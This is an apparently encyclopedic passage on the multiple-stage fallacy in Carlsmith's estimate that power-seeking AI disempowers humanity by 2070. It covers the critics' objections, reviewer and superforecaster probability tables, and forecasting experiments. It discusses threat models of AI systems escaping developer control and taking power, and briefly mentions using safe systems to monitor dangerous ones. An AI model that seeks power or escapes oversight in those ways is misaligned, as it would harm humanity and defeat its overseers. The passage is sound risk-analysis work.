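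Yudkowsky called the approach a "doomed methodology" and recommended giving it up rather than correcting for these errors. In an extract from his essay *Hero Licensing* that Bensinger posted, he wrote that by the time people have multiplied four factors, they have in effect answered "no" to most real-world questions. His advice goes much further than his diagnosis supports, because if people update too little, they could learn to update more, and someone who drops the stages still has to get a probability some other way.

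### A hidden common cause

The error can be large when one unknown fact affects every stage. Suppose a disaster requires six stages, and the world is equally likely to be "hard" or "easy" for the people trying to prevent it. In a hard world each stage has a 90% chance of happening, and in an easy world each has a 30% chance. Within either world, the stages are independent.

The probability of any one stage, taken by itself, is

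0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6

Multiplying six of these gives 4.7%. But the true probability of all six is

0.5 × 0.9^6 + 0.5 × 0.3^6 = 0.266

or 26.6%, which is almost six times as high. The difference arises because every stage that happens is evidence that the world is hard. After one stage, the probability of a hard world rises from 50% to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%, and this makes the next stage more likely too.

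| Stage | Chance that the world is hard, given the earlier stages | Correct chance of this stage | Correct product so far | Product if every stage stays at 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 2 | 75% | 75% | 45% | 36% |
| 3 | 90% | 84% | 38% | 22% |
| 4 | 96% | 88% | 33% | 13% |
| 5 | 99% | 89% | 30% | 7.8% |
| 6 | over 99% | 90% | 26.6% | 4.7% |

Someone who answers 60% six times is right about each stage considered alone, so checking the numbers one at a time wouldn't reveal the mistake. A forecaster who updates only halfway from 60% to the correct figure at each stage still gets 12% overall, less than half the true probability.

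Almost all of the 26.6% comes from the hard world, so estimating how likely that world is would help the forecaster more than refining the estimate for the sixth stage. Christiano made a similar point in the discussion of Carlsmith's report. He wrote that when people are competently trying to achieve something, most of the uncertainty is about how hard and how effectively they are trying. Both affect every step, so a forecaster who overlooks this shared influence will underestimate the chance of success.

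The size of the error depends on how much the hidden fact matters. If each stage has a 70% chance in a hard world and 50% in an easy one, each still has a 60% chance by itself, but the true probability of all six is only 6.7%. Multiplying the separate figures still gives 4.7%, so the error is much smaller.

Carlsmith's 5.1% is close to the wrong answer in the first example only by coincidence. He gave each credence assuming the earlier premises were true, so he had already tried to do the updating that the careless forecaster leaves out. The example shows how much it would matter if he had updated too little. To show that he did, a critic has to name a common cause and argue that his credences don't reflect it.

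### Bensinger's objection to 95% confidence

Bensinger began by restating Carlsmith's 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 as a 95% chance of no such catastrophe, which seemed to him "an awful lot of confidence". He asked what evidence would raise the estimate if everything known in 2021 left it at about 6%, and what the world would look like if the claim were plausibly true. He guessed that the multiple-stage fallacy explained much of his disagreement with Carlsmith.

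He also thought that people in effective altruism, the wider movement around Open Philanthropy, published low numbers for AI risk because low numbers sound cautious. His examples included a 2017 summary by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1% and 10%. In his view, forecasting 5% is as firm a position as forecasting 95%.

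Christiano disagreed with this last point. Most events as specific as "humans build an AI that permanently takes power from them" never happen. People take this one seriously only because there is an argument for it, so they have to ask how likely that argument is to be right. He thought the argument did need several things to be true. People must be able to build such a system by the date in question, they must decide to build it, and the system must then act against them even though they have every reason to prevent it. But he thought some of these steps were very likely and that people should be willing to give them high probabilities.

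Carlsmith accepted that 5% might be too low, but he thought that whether 95% confidence is suspicious depends on what the confidence is about. He imagined a man, Bob, whose predictions have been wrong 99 times out of 100. A sensible person will doubt Bob's next prediction even if it turns out to be right, since the world may look the same beforehand either way.

Carlsmith also said he would raise his estimate if his reasons for optimism turned out to be weak, if a body of experts as established as climate scientists agreed on a higher figure, or if people who had correctly predicted similar catastrophes decades ahead gave a high forecast. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, answered Bensinger's question about evidence more directly. If doom were likely, he would expect people to chase money and power more single-mindedly than they do and to be much worse at cooperating. For example, there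 might have been a nuclear war after the Second World War, and planes would crash far more often.

Christiano and Carlsmith have the stronger argument here. Any probability can be restated as confidence in the opposite outcome, so restating it doesn't show which side is overconfident. Bensinger's objection persuades only someone who already thinks, as he did, that catastrophe will happen unless something prevents it.

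### Soares on "reasonable uncertainty"

Soares concentrated on middling probabilities. Someone who tries to look "reasonably uncertain" about every stage will choose numbers around one half, he argued, and the product of *n* such numbers is about

1 / 2^n

Assigning 50% to every stage gives 1.6% for six stages and 12.5% for three. Soares noticed that Carlsmith's answer, which was 5% with either number of premises, lies between these figures and close to their geometric mean of 4.4%. He worried that the probabilities in the report were "mostly an exercise in deploying the multi-stage fallacy".

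This comparison is weak evidence. Carlsmith's six premises gave about three times the probability that six 50% premises would give, and his three premises gave a little more than a third of what three 50% premises would give. If a pull towards 50% had determined his answers, the shorter version should have come out about eight times higher than the longer one, but he deliberately tried to make the two agree, which could have hidden some of that difference.

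Soares's numbers are more informative because he wrote them down quickly. His figures for three premises gave 77%. He guessed that six premises would give a lower answer, then chose 85%, 100%, 90%, 95%, 95% and 100%, which multiply to 69%. He took the drop as a sign that he had made the same mistake.

His numbers support this. The claim that safe systems are much harder to build appears in both versions, and because he was certain about the incentives, it should have had the same probability in both. He gave it 95% in the short version and 90% in the long one, which accounts for about half of the drop. The rest comes from the end of the argument, where a single step at 95% became two steps at 95% and a third at 100%. The effect is small, and the numbers come from one person, who expected it and was rounding to the nearest 5%.

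To fix this, Soares wanted the probabilities of later stages to be so high that splitting the argument further could not lower the total. His reason resembles the hidden-cause example. If the first one or two surprises on a list have come true, some underlying force probably caused them and will cause the others, and whoever wrote the list was probably "onto something".

### A list of requirements for survival

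Carlsmith had also tried rewording his argument as a list of ways to avoid catastrophe, which gave humanity about a 95% chance. Soares found this no comfort. Any one item on that list is enough to save humanity, so even chances push the answer upwards, to 63/64 for six items and 7/8 for three. He wanted to see a list of things that humanity needs in order to survive, all of them at once, and offered an example:

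- at least 20 years to prepare (50%)
- a technical problem that turns out to be pretty easy (75%)
- a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it competently (60%)

The product is 22.5%, which leaves a 77.5% chance of disaster. Soares said that these weren't his own estimates. He wanted to show that either outcome can look unlikely if you list the requirements for it, and he feared that Carlsmith's answer depended mainly on having listed the requirements for catastrophe rather than for avoiding it.

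Carlsmith found the example helpful, but replied that it depends on whether survival really needs all three. He thought it surely might not. People might cope with less than 20 years, and a mediocre research community might solve a pretty easy problem. If humanity still has an even chance when something on the list is missing, its chance of survival is

0.225 + 0.775 × 0.5 ≈ 0.61

If that chance is only 20%, the total is 38%. So 22.5% is a minimum for survival, just as 5.1% is a minimum for catastrophe on Carlsmith's credences. The two minimums are compatible, and together they imply only that the risk is between 5.1% and 77.5%.

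Soares's exercise therefore exposes a hidden assumption. Anyone who finds both lists convincing has to decide what happens in the cases that neither list covers, and multiplying the probabilities in either list doesn't provide that information.

### How many things an argument needs

Carlsmith's general reply was that some arguments do need many separate things to be true. His example was a prediction that next New Year's Day, shortly after winning the lottery, you will be hit by lightning while a shark eats you. Anyone judging this should split it into separate events and multiply their probabilities. So neither "use fewer stages" nor "look for more routes" can be a general rule. The skill is to divide an argument where the events are separate.

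If one fact connects several stages, he thought it should become a premise. For example, if Trump's chances at every stage depend on whether he is a really effective campaigner, the forecaster should estimate that first:

P(wins) = P(effective) × P(wins | effective) + P(not effective) × P(wins | not effective)

This calculation gave 26.6% for the hard and easy worlds. It also allows for Trump winning without being an effective campaigner. Carlsmith added that stages can be correlated because of the person who lists them. If a chief executive announces a detailed plan, the steps are more likely to happen together because the executive is pushing for all of them. Even in the lightning and shark example, a listener who then wins the lottery should start to suspect that the predictor knows something.

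He thought the argument about AI needed at least two separate claims, that advanced AI arrives and that everyone dies as a result, and probably three: AI arrives by 2070, making it safe is a nontrivial problem, and people fail to solve it. Reasonable people could be uncertain about each for different reasons. He thought the difficulty of the technical problem had little to do with when AI arrives or how well society responds. The best link he could find between these questions was that if Yudkowsky is right about one, Yudkowsky is more likely to be right about the others.

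Whether these claims are separate depends partly on what "difficult" means. Soares expected the problem to be too hard to solve between the time one team builds a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody uses one recklessly, but he didn't expect it to be harder than anything people had faced before. Whether the problem is too hard in this sense depends on the time available and the developers' competence. Competence also affects whether people use unsafe systems and whether they recover from the damage. Carlsmith is right about the technical problem alone, but his later premises are also about what people will do, and Soares's common cause is plausible there.

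Carlsmith conceded part of this. He listed general incompetence and a very fast advance in AI as other possible common causes. He said he had been thinking of changing the probability of his fifth premise, that humanity loses nearly all its power, because this is more likely in worlds with a trillion dollars of damage. He gave no new number, but raising it from 40% to 60% would have raised his total from 5.1% to 7.7%.

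He conceded less about catastrophes that happen without all six premises being true. In his reply to Bensinger, he wrote that almost any such catastrophe involves the last three premises, and that the first is easy to satisfy. The likely exceptions are therefore cases where the incentives are weak, or where safety is easy and people fail anyway. He didn't think these made up more than about half of the total risk. On his original credences, the total would then be at most about 10%.

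Carlsmith expected most of the disagreement to be about his probabilities for the premises rather than about multiplying them. Soares got 69% from the same six premises, which supports this. Carlsmith said they differed because he gave real weight to hopeful possibilities on many questions where Soares was more than 90% sure of the opposite, and that "this adds up".

Soares agreed that some arguments are conjunctive and others disjunctive, but he thought Carlsmith had reversed them and that survival was the outcome with many requirements. He added that listing ways to survive makes survival look too likely unless the forecaster is very good at pushing conditional probabilities towards the extremes, and he saw no sign of that skill in the report.

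### Kaufman's frozen brain and the sales funnel

Yudkowsky's other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics would work for him. Cryonics means freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. Kaufman had listed everything that had to go right and multiplied the probabilities. Yudkowsky called this "an absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

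Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and said so in a footnote. For example, his cryonics organisation would obviously be more likely to go bankrupt if society collapsed, so his figure for bankruptcy assumed that society had survived. He also thought it unlikely that simulating his brain would be too expensive, because a world that had reached that stage would probably have cheap and powerful computers. Yudkowsky accused people of leaving out updates of this kind.

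Kaufman had also considered other routes, but he gave the best alternative, reviving the body itself, less than a 0.1% chance. He denied being a motivated sceptic. He wanted cryonics to work, and before doing the calculation he had chosen a probability above which he would sign up. He admitted that his first attempt had too many categories for "other" problems, which together gave a 75% chance of failure. He had corrected this in the version that Yudkowsky criticized.

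He also agreed that it is very hard to imagine several surprising events and fully absorb their implications, and said this was a reason to take forecasts made this way less seriously. But he thought going through the steps helps people avoid the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect projects to go more smoothly than they do. Two examples were too few to show whether the method usually helps or hurts.

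Kaufman's own example of success was the conversion funnel, which businesses use to estimate how many people will complete a series of steps. To take invented numbers, suppose that 10,000 people visit a shop's website, 20% of them look at a product, 30% of those put it in their basket, and half of those pay. The shop gets 300 orders, from 3% of its visitors. Kaufman said such estimates do "pretty well", and much better than guessing the final rate directly, though he gave no figures.

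The funnel shows that a chain of stages can work, but a shop has data that Carlsmith lacked. It can count how many people with something in their basket go on to pay. Those people are keener to buy than the average visitor, but the measured rate already reflects that, so nobody has to imagine how they differ. Carlsmith had to imagine a world in which AI systems have already caused a trillion dollars of damage, which nobody has observed. His position was more like that of a new business guessing its rates before it has any customers.

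### The same mistake in arguments for doom

Critics of Yudkowsky's side have used the objection against arguments for doom. In the dialogue *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, the pessimist Doomimir says that perhaps two dozen things will change when AI systems become too powerful for people to correct. He argues that disaster is almost certain because people won't anticipate and solve every problem on the first try. The optimist Simplicia asks whether this is the multiple-stage fallacy.

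She supposes that an outcome has a true probability of 90% and that someone divides it into 24 requirements. If they give each requirement 95%, which looks generous, and treat them all as independent, they get only 29%. To get back to 90%, they would have to give each about 99.6%, a number few people would dare to write. She points out that someone could have used the same reasoning to argue that image generators would never work, because they have to learn what hands look like, what birds look like, which colours go well together and so on. Those problems were related, and one method of training solved them together.

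Doomimir calls this a stupid question and doesn't answer it. A reader replied that there is also a "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the multiplication rule is false. The reader thought Yudkowsky and Soares had found two real mistakes, which were treating optional stages as required and failing to update on earlier stages. But the reader also thought others had remembered only the name and become suspicious of any argument with stages. This reply is the best short account of the dispute, because it explains why Carlsmith's figure could be far too low and why we can't conclude that it is from the number of premises.

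The same reader applied it to AI developers. If a team keeps noticing and fixing problems only after they happen, that is a reason to expect it won't prevent the next one. There is more reason to hope that a team will prevent a serious problem if it has prevented every minor one. A list of 24 separate chances to fail leaves out this track record, which may matter more than any item on the list.

Listing alternative routes to an outcome can exaggerate its probability in a similar way. In the example with the hard and easy worlds, anyone who treats the six stages as independent will estimate a 95% chance that at least one fails and prevents the disaster, when the true figure is 73%. Reluctance to use small numbers has the same effect. If a writer gives each of six independent routes to catastrophe a 20% chance when 5% would have been right, the chance of at least one comes out at 74% instead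 of 26%.

Lewis thought that forecasters of world events usually err by overestimating the chance that something will happen. A clash between two countries, for example, makes them raise the probability of war too far, he wrote. Asking about each step on the way to war tends to bring their estimates down, which is why better forecasters often break questions up. He thought the longest chain he had used himself had four steps. Yudkowsky believed that people who imagine an earlier stage coming true don't raise the later probabilities enough. They could both be right, because Lewis was describing reactions to real events rather than imagined ones.

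## Surveys and experiments on probabilities given in stages

Part of the multiple-stage objection is a prediction that people who estimate an outcome's probability in stages will give too low a number. Nobody can check Carlsmith's 5% against the truth yet, but more than thirty people have assigned their own probabilities to his six premises, and psychologists have studied similar judgments where they could calculate the right answer.

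### Twelve reviews of Carlsmith's report

Reviewers of the report filled out a form, Open Philanthropy's *Alignment report reviewer questions*. They commented on each part of the argument, gave a probability for each premise, and then gave an overall probability of catastrophe by 2070 from scenarios in which all six premises are true. They could give rough numbers, and Carlsmith answered their questions by email or telephone while they read.

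The reviewers included philosophers, AI safety researchers and forecasters. Soares's figures below come from his published comments. The "product" column shows each reviewer's own answers multiplied together.

| Reviewer | Feasible by 2070 | Strong incentives | Safety much harder | Over $1 trillion damage | Humans lose power | Catastrophe | Product | Stated overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
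| Soares | 85% | – | 95% | 95% for the last three together | – | – | 77% | over 77% |
| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Levinstein | 75% | 65% | 65% | 80% | 50% | 90% | 11% | 12% |
| Nanda | 65% | 50% | 70% | 63% | 64% | 98% | 9% | 9% |
| Tarsney | 55% | 80% | 50% | 40% | 50% | 80% | 3.5% | 3.5% |
| Anonymous 1 | 90% | 50% | 80% | 10% | 90% | 70% | 2.3% | 2% |
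| Wallace | 10% | 80% | 30% | 95% | 75% | – | 1.7% | 2% |
| Aschenbrenner | 25% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 20% | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Garfinkel | 30% | 80% | 15% | 50% | 30% | 75% | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| Anonymous 2 | over 99% | 50% | – | over 80% | far below 1% | far below 0.1% | – | below 0.001% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Seven reviewers gave a lower overall figure than Carlsmith and five gave a higher one. The highest is nearly four million times the lowest.

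The last two columns are a weak test of the objection, because most of the overall figures are so close to the products that the reviewers probably got them by multiplying. Lifland wrote his multiplication out. Kokotajlo, however, was worried about the multiple-stage fallacy, and his overall figure is one and a half times his product. Some of that difference may come from catastrophes that could happen even if one of the premises were false.

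Reviewers also saw Carlsmith's numbers before choosing their own, which may have pulled their answers towards his. For example, four of them gave exactly his 80% for incentives. If his numbers did influence them, their independent estimates would have differed even more.

The table gives some idea of how much a shared outlook matters. Nine reviewers gave a number for every premise. Averaging each of their six columns and multiplying the averages gives 5.6%, while averaging their nine products gives 11.2%. The second figure is the right one for someone who thinks the nine are equally likely to be correct. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave high probabilities for nearly every premise, so if the first four came true, that would be a reason to trust them more than Thorstad about the fifth. Multiplying the averages leaves this out. This is the same mistake as in the example with the hard and easy worlds.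 Here it halves the answer, though Kokotajlo alone accounts for more than 40% of the higher figure.

Garfinkel found the report much clearer than almost all other writing on the subject, but he wasn't sure which outcomes count as humanity losing its power. Extinction obviously does, but he was less sure about a world like the one in Robin Hanson's book *The Age of Em*, in which software copies of human minds run the economy. Carlsmith answered that it depends on whether the copies count as human and on how deliberately people handed over control, and he accepted that some cases are borderline. Two reviewers may therefore give different numbers for the fifth premise because they picture different worlds. Splitting the argument into stages shows which premise they differ on, but not whether they interpret it the same way.

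### Lifland's win conditions

Eli Lifland, a forecaster, argued in his review that Carlsmith's framing lowers people's estimates. He wanted people to think about AI the way players of a strategy board game think about "win conditions", positions from which they feel confident of winning. Safe advanced systems might eventually reduce the chance of anyone building a dangerous one to almost zero. Before that, the main developers might agree to slow down, use safe but less capable systems to watch for dangerous ones, and do a lot of safety research.

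The six premises instead lead a reader to picture a particular AI system, or a few of them, and ask whether it would take over. Lifland thought this makes it hard to allow for the number of people who could build one. Suppose that twenty developers each have a 5% chance of releasing a system that escapes their control, and that these chances are independent. (The numbers are invented.) The probability that at least one does so is

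1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64%

Someone who pictures a single developer will give a probability closer to 5%. Lifland added that when many actors are involved, the right probability for a premise may be very high, and people are reluctant to give very high probabilities.

Carlsmith replied that the chance of reaching a good future depends on too much outside his subject, such as people misusing obedient AI, or dangers unrelated to AI. He agreed that the report could have put more emphasis on the need for a state in which nobody deploys a system that disempowers humanity. Lifland answered that even someone who only wants to avoid obvious catastrophes has to ask which states are stable enough to avoid them.

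This is a good argument about what the fourth and fifth premises should include. It is weaker evidence that the format lowers estimates, because Lifland offered no data on how readers respond to it. He reached 30% with Carlsmith's own six premises, and thought catastrophes outside them would bring the total to between 35% and 40%. The format therefore doesn't prevent a reader who has noticed the problem from reaching a high estimate.

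### The superforecasters

A larger group judged the same premises for Good Judgment, a forecasting company. The FTX Future Fund, a grantmaker backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, started the project in 2022. After FTX collapsed, Open Philanthropy took over the funding with a $231,000 contract. Twenty-one superforecasters, ten of them listed as AI experts, reviewed the report separately in September 2022. They then discussed the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform, and everyone could make a final forecast in May 2023. Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

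| Premise | Carlsmith | Median of separate reviews, 2022 | Median of final forecasts, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems feasible by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safety much harder | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Nearly all humans lose power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| The six figures multiplied | 5.1% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
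| Median overall figure | – | 0.3% | 1% |

In the final figures, the superforecasters gave the first three premises together about twice the probability that Carlsmith did, and the last three together about one-fiftieth. They expected people to want dangerous systems and to find safe ones hard to make, but they also expected people to cope with the danger. Both sides used the same six premises, so their disagreement can't be due to the format.

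In the final round the median overall figure was five times the product of the medians, which is what Soares would expect, but in the first round it was only a third of the product. Such gaps are common with medians, even when every forecaster multiplies correctly. Suppose three forecasters judge two premises, and one says 20% and 80%, another 80% and 20%, and another 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, and multiplying the medians gives 4%. The forecasters' own products are 16%, 16% and 4%, with a median of 16%.

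The relevant comparison is between the product of a forecaster's premise probabilities and the overall probability the same forecaster would have given directly. In its survey, Good Judgment explained the multiple-stage fallacy, then asked forecasters whether these two numbers differed significantly and in which direction. Carlsmith did not tally the answers in his summary, but each forecaster's premise and overall figures are public. For 13 of the 21, the overall figure is very close to the product, so they either multiplied or saw no reason to depart from the result.

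Two of the others gave overall figures far above their products. One had a product of 0.007% and an overall figure of 5%, and the other had 0.4% and 15%. Each overall figure matches the forecaster's answer to the fifth premise, so these two may have read that question as asking for an overall probability instead of a conditional one. Two more had smaller gaps in opposite directions, one with a product of 2.8% and an overall figure of 5%, the other with 16% and 12%. The remaining four can't be compared exactly, for example because the forecaster left out a premise or gave two different answers.

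The published figures don't measure the effect the objection predicts. A proper test would ask some people for an overall probability before they see the premises, and have others start with the premises.

The superforecasters' separate reviews are evidence against the idea that forecasters shy away from extreme probabilities. More than a fifth of their answers were 90% or higher, about as many were 10% or lower, and some superforecasters gave 100% for a premise. They may still have used extreme numbers on the wrong questions.

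Good Judgment also asked broader questions, and the final medians were a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if that happens, a 6% chance that loss of control over it causes an existential catastrophe by 2200. Multiplying these gives 2.4%, compared with 1% for the six premises. Soares would expect the broader questions to give the higher figure, but the catastrophe question also covers 130 more years and more kinds of catastrophe. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of APS systems by 2070, twice their figure for AGI. Carlsmith pointed out that the two thresholds differ, but wasn't sure they differ enough to explain the gap.

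He lowered his own confidence only somewhat, because he had already assumed that many thoughtful people would give lower numbers than his, the written reviews hadn't changed his mind much, and superforecasters have less of a track record on distant questions. He also regarded the sixth premise as largely a matter of ethics. But he accepted that if higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, lower ones should make him less worried.

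The Forecasting Research Institute later checked 38 short-term questions from its 2022 tournament. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reported that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Language models had scored well above the forecasts on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading. These results provide little direct evidence about the fifth premise, but they make it harder to treat superforecasters' low numbers as a neutral standard.

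### Judging several events at once

Experiments on simpler questions have found an error in the opposite direction. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, had people choose between two gambles, one on a single event and the other on a series of events. For example, a person might choose between drawing a red marble from a bag that is half red, and drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that is 90% red, putting the marble back each time. The second gamble looks attractive because each draw is so likely to succeed, but its chance is

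0.9^7 ≈ 48%

Bar-Hillel found that people judge a compound event to be closer in probability to its components than it really is. They therefore overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen, and underestimate the chance that at least one will.

Later researchers found much the same. Beyth-Marom (1981), in *The Subjective Probability of Conjunctions*, studied the tendency to overestimate the probability of combined events, using repeated and one-off events with and without causal links, and concluded that people use different strategies in different situations. Nilsson, Rieskamp and Jenny (2013), in *Exploring the Overestimation of Conjunctive Probabilities*, gave participants more experience of the individual events. The participants' estimates then followed the true probabilities of the combinations more closely, but were still too high.

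These participants' error and the one Yudkowsky describes can both be real, though they seem to contradict each other. The participants judged the series as a whole, while Carlsmith estimated a probability for each premise and multiplied them, which avoids their error. The multiple-stage objection is about the numbers that go into the multiplication, which people already know in the marble example.

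Given these experiments, a gap between the two methods wouldn't by itself show which number to trust. If the superforecasters had given direct estimates well above their products, Soares could say that multiplying had pushed the products down. But Bar-Hillel's result suggests that the direct estimates could instead have been too high, because people underestimate how quickly a chain of likely events becomes unlikely.

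Marbles are also a poor model of Carlsmith's problem because the draws are independent, so nobody has to imagine how six red marbles would change the chance of a seventh. Carlsmith's premises are connected, and nobody knows their true probabilities. Beyth-Marom's one-off, causally linked events are closer to his problem, but they still don't require anyone to imagine a world decades away.

A reluctance to use extreme numbers can also make the product of a chain of probabilities too low or too high. Suppose that people move every probability a tenth of the way towards 50%. A belief of 95% becomes 90.5%, and six of these multiply to 55% when the right answer is 74%. But a belief of 20% becomes 23%, which makes the product too high. Carlsmith gave two premises 40%, so correcting for a shift of this size would lower those two figures and raise the other four. His total would rise only from 5.1%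 to 5.6%.

A pull towards the middle can't turn a belief above 50% into an answer of 40%, so it can't explain why Carlsmith's figure for the difficulty of safety is so far below Soares's. Carlsmith must have believed something different from Soares, or failed to update on the earlier premises.

### Describing an outcome in more detail

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory gives the objectors more help. According to the theory, people judge descriptions of events by how much evidence for each comes to mind, which Tversky and Koehler called its support. The judged probability of A, when the alternative is B, is

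P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A as described. Splitting a description into its parts tends to increase its total support. For example, people usually think it more likely that someone will die of "heart disease, cancer or some other natural cause" than of "natural causes", although the two mean the same thing. The longer description reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise have neglected.

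A list of six premises could have this effect on the alternative to catastrophe. Each premise is a point at which things might turn out well, and the reader stops at each to think of reasons why they would. Suppose that catastrophe begins with a support of 1 and its absence with a support of 4, which gives a 20% risk. If thinking about six ways out raises the support for the second to 9, the judged risk falls to 10%. (These numbers are invented too.)

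The same theory implies that listing routes to catastrophe will make catastrophe look more likely. It doesn't show whether the longer description gives a more accurate number, since the possibilities it brings to mind may be real ones that a direct estimate would have missed. Judging a premise such as "strong incentives" is also a different task from comparing causes of death, so applying the theory to Carlsmith's report takes some guesswork.

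### Does breaking up a forecast help?

An estimate in stages can be biased and still be the best available. Researchers who study forecasting call the general technique decomposition. J. Scott Armstrong and Donald MacGregor mostly studied how people estimate unknown quantities by splitting them into factors, and found that it helps most with quantities people know little about. A firm might forecast its sales, for instance, as

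sales = size of the market × share of the market

If the firm overestimates the market and underestimates the share, the errors partly cancel. Probabilities also multiply, but none can exceed 100%, so each added stage lowers the product or leaves it unchanged.

A 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, which the pseudonymous writer niplav (2024) quotes at length, found surprisingly little research on when splitting a forecast into parts works. Only a few studies had compared it with a control group that made whole forecasts. In one, Edmundson had people extend a series of figures into the future. Those who estimated the trend, the seasonal pattern and the random part separately did better than those who forecast the whole. In another, where several special events had disturbed the figures at once, people were more accurate when they estimated each event's effect separately.

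Lawrence and colleagues also cited Goodwin and Wright's warning that decomposition can make forecasts worse if the parts are less familiar or harder to think about than the whole, or if there are so many parts that the forecaster gets tired. The first condition probably applies to Carlsmith's later premises. People have some practice in judging whether a new technology is dangerous, but none in judging a world where AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage.

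niplav noticed that separating a trend from a seasonal pattern has little to do with multiplying probabilities for a yes-or-no question, and ran a small test on a language model. The model was a 2023 version of GPT-4, and the 100 questions came from Metaculus and had resolved after the model's training ended. niplav asked for a direct probability, and separately for a list of necessary conditions with a conditional probability for each.

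The direct forecasts had an average log score of −0.439 and the multiplied forecasts −0.206, where a score closer to zero is better. If niplav used natural logarithms, these scores are equivalent to giving the actual outcome a 64% chance with direct forecasts and an 81% chance with multiplied forecasts. niplav had been 75% confident that the direct forecasts would win. Afterwards niplav still guessed that multiplying pushes probabilities towards zero, but thought that this matters less than the more careful thinking that listing the conditions encourages.

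The comparison was not quite fair, because the model had to give only a number when forecasting directly, while the other instructions let it write out its reasoning first, which often improves a model's answers whatever the format. niplav suspected this, and gave a 55% chance that telling the model to think step by step would do even better. If most of the questions resolved "no", any method that pushes probabilities towards zero would also have scored well. But the test did measure accuracy, which very few people in this dispute have tried to do.

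### Ten steps to less than 1%

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders took the method further than Carlsmith in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, an essay for Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Sanders, who has done well in several forecasting competitions, was a research engineer at OpenAI. They estimated the chance that by 2043 AI will do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they defined as at most $25 for the equivalent of an hour of human work. They listed ten events that had to happen first.

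| Step, given the earlier ones | Probability |
|---|---|
| Algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
| A way for AGI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running cost below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Cheap, good robots in large numbers | 60% |
| Massive growth in chips and power | 46% |
| No derailment by regulation | 70% |
| No derailment by delay that AI causes | 90% |
| No derailment by war | 70% |
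| No derailment by pandemics | 90% |
| No derailment by severe depressions | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledged that any framework with ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that theirs avoided the two usual mistakes because its steps were general enough to cover different technologies and its probabilities were properly conditional. For example, they expected chip factories to be built far faster than usual in a world on its way to AGI. They also thought such a world would have a higher risk of war and disruptive regulation, so updating on earlier steps made some later ones less likely.

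One commenter made detailed objections under the essay. It wasn't clear what the 60% for algorithms meant, because the next steps seemed to charge again for algorithms that learn too slowly or cost too much to run. More generally, the essay treated as separate requirements things that can make up for one another. If software turns out to be very efficient, AGI can be cheap even on expensive chips. The commenter compared this to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above average. The answer is one half, if their distributions are symmetrical. Someone who requires every one of the five to be above average will say

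1 / 2^5 ≈ 3%

Sanders answered that this would be true of unconditional probabilities, but that the essay had used conditional ones. His reply misses part of the point, because conditional probabilities correct for links between the steps but don't add back the cases in which a step fails and a success elsewhere compensates for it. The commenter partly withdrew the complaint after noticing that the cost step allowed for software much better than the brain, but still couldn't see what the first two steps were for.

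They also disagreed about the inputs. The commenter thought developers could run thousands of copies of a system at once, so learning physical skills wouldn't take long. Sanders replied that learning from the real world is slow however many copies there are, citing self-driving cars. The commenter read the cost estimate as assuming that a single signal at a synapse takes between one and ten million FLOP, whereas Carlsmith's count for the brain used about one. Sanders denied that the essay relied on simulating nerve cells precisely.

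He thought the total was low because he was uncertain about each step, and that his critic was more confident than he was. Soares had complained about the same attitude in Carlsmith's report. With ten steps, moderate uncertainty about each multiplies out to 99.6% confidence that the outcome won't happen. For the total to reach 10%, the steps would have to average about 79%. In the same year, the superforecasters gave AGI a 12% chance by 2043, though they used a different definition.

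The essay's forecast period has more than sixteen years left. Even if developers had already achieved the first two steps, the probabilities of the remaining eight would multiply to only 1.7%. The step on running cost has a larger effect, and if it were certain as well, the total would be about 10%.

### The size of the effect and the size of the disagreement

Experiments have shown that people misjudge how likely several events are to happen together, and that describing an outcome in more detail can make it seem more likely. The error that matters most to the case against Carlsmith is updating too little on the earlier premises when estimating the later ones. This is still a conjecture, because nobody has measured it in forecasts about AI.

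The available figures suggest that the format has a modest effect. Soares's estimate fell from 77% to 69% when he used more premises. Kokotajlo's overall figure was one and a half times the product of his stage probabilities, and allowing for the reviewers' shared outlooks doubled their average. The fivefold gap in the superforecasters' final medians is larger, but some or all of it may result from using medians. The true effect could be larger than these figures suggest, because a bias that affected all reviewers equally would not show up in a comparison between them.

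The effect of giving probabilities in stages would have to be enormous to explain the reviewers' disagreement. Even without Thorstad and the second anonymous reviewer, the highest overall estimate is about 190 times the lowest. Garfinkel and Lifland both assigned probabilities to all six premises and multiplied them, but Lifland's result was about 75 times higher. The largest single reason is that Lifland thought it five times as likely as Garfinkel did that safe systems would be much harder to build than unsafe ones.

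## AI progress since 2020 against the report's assumptions

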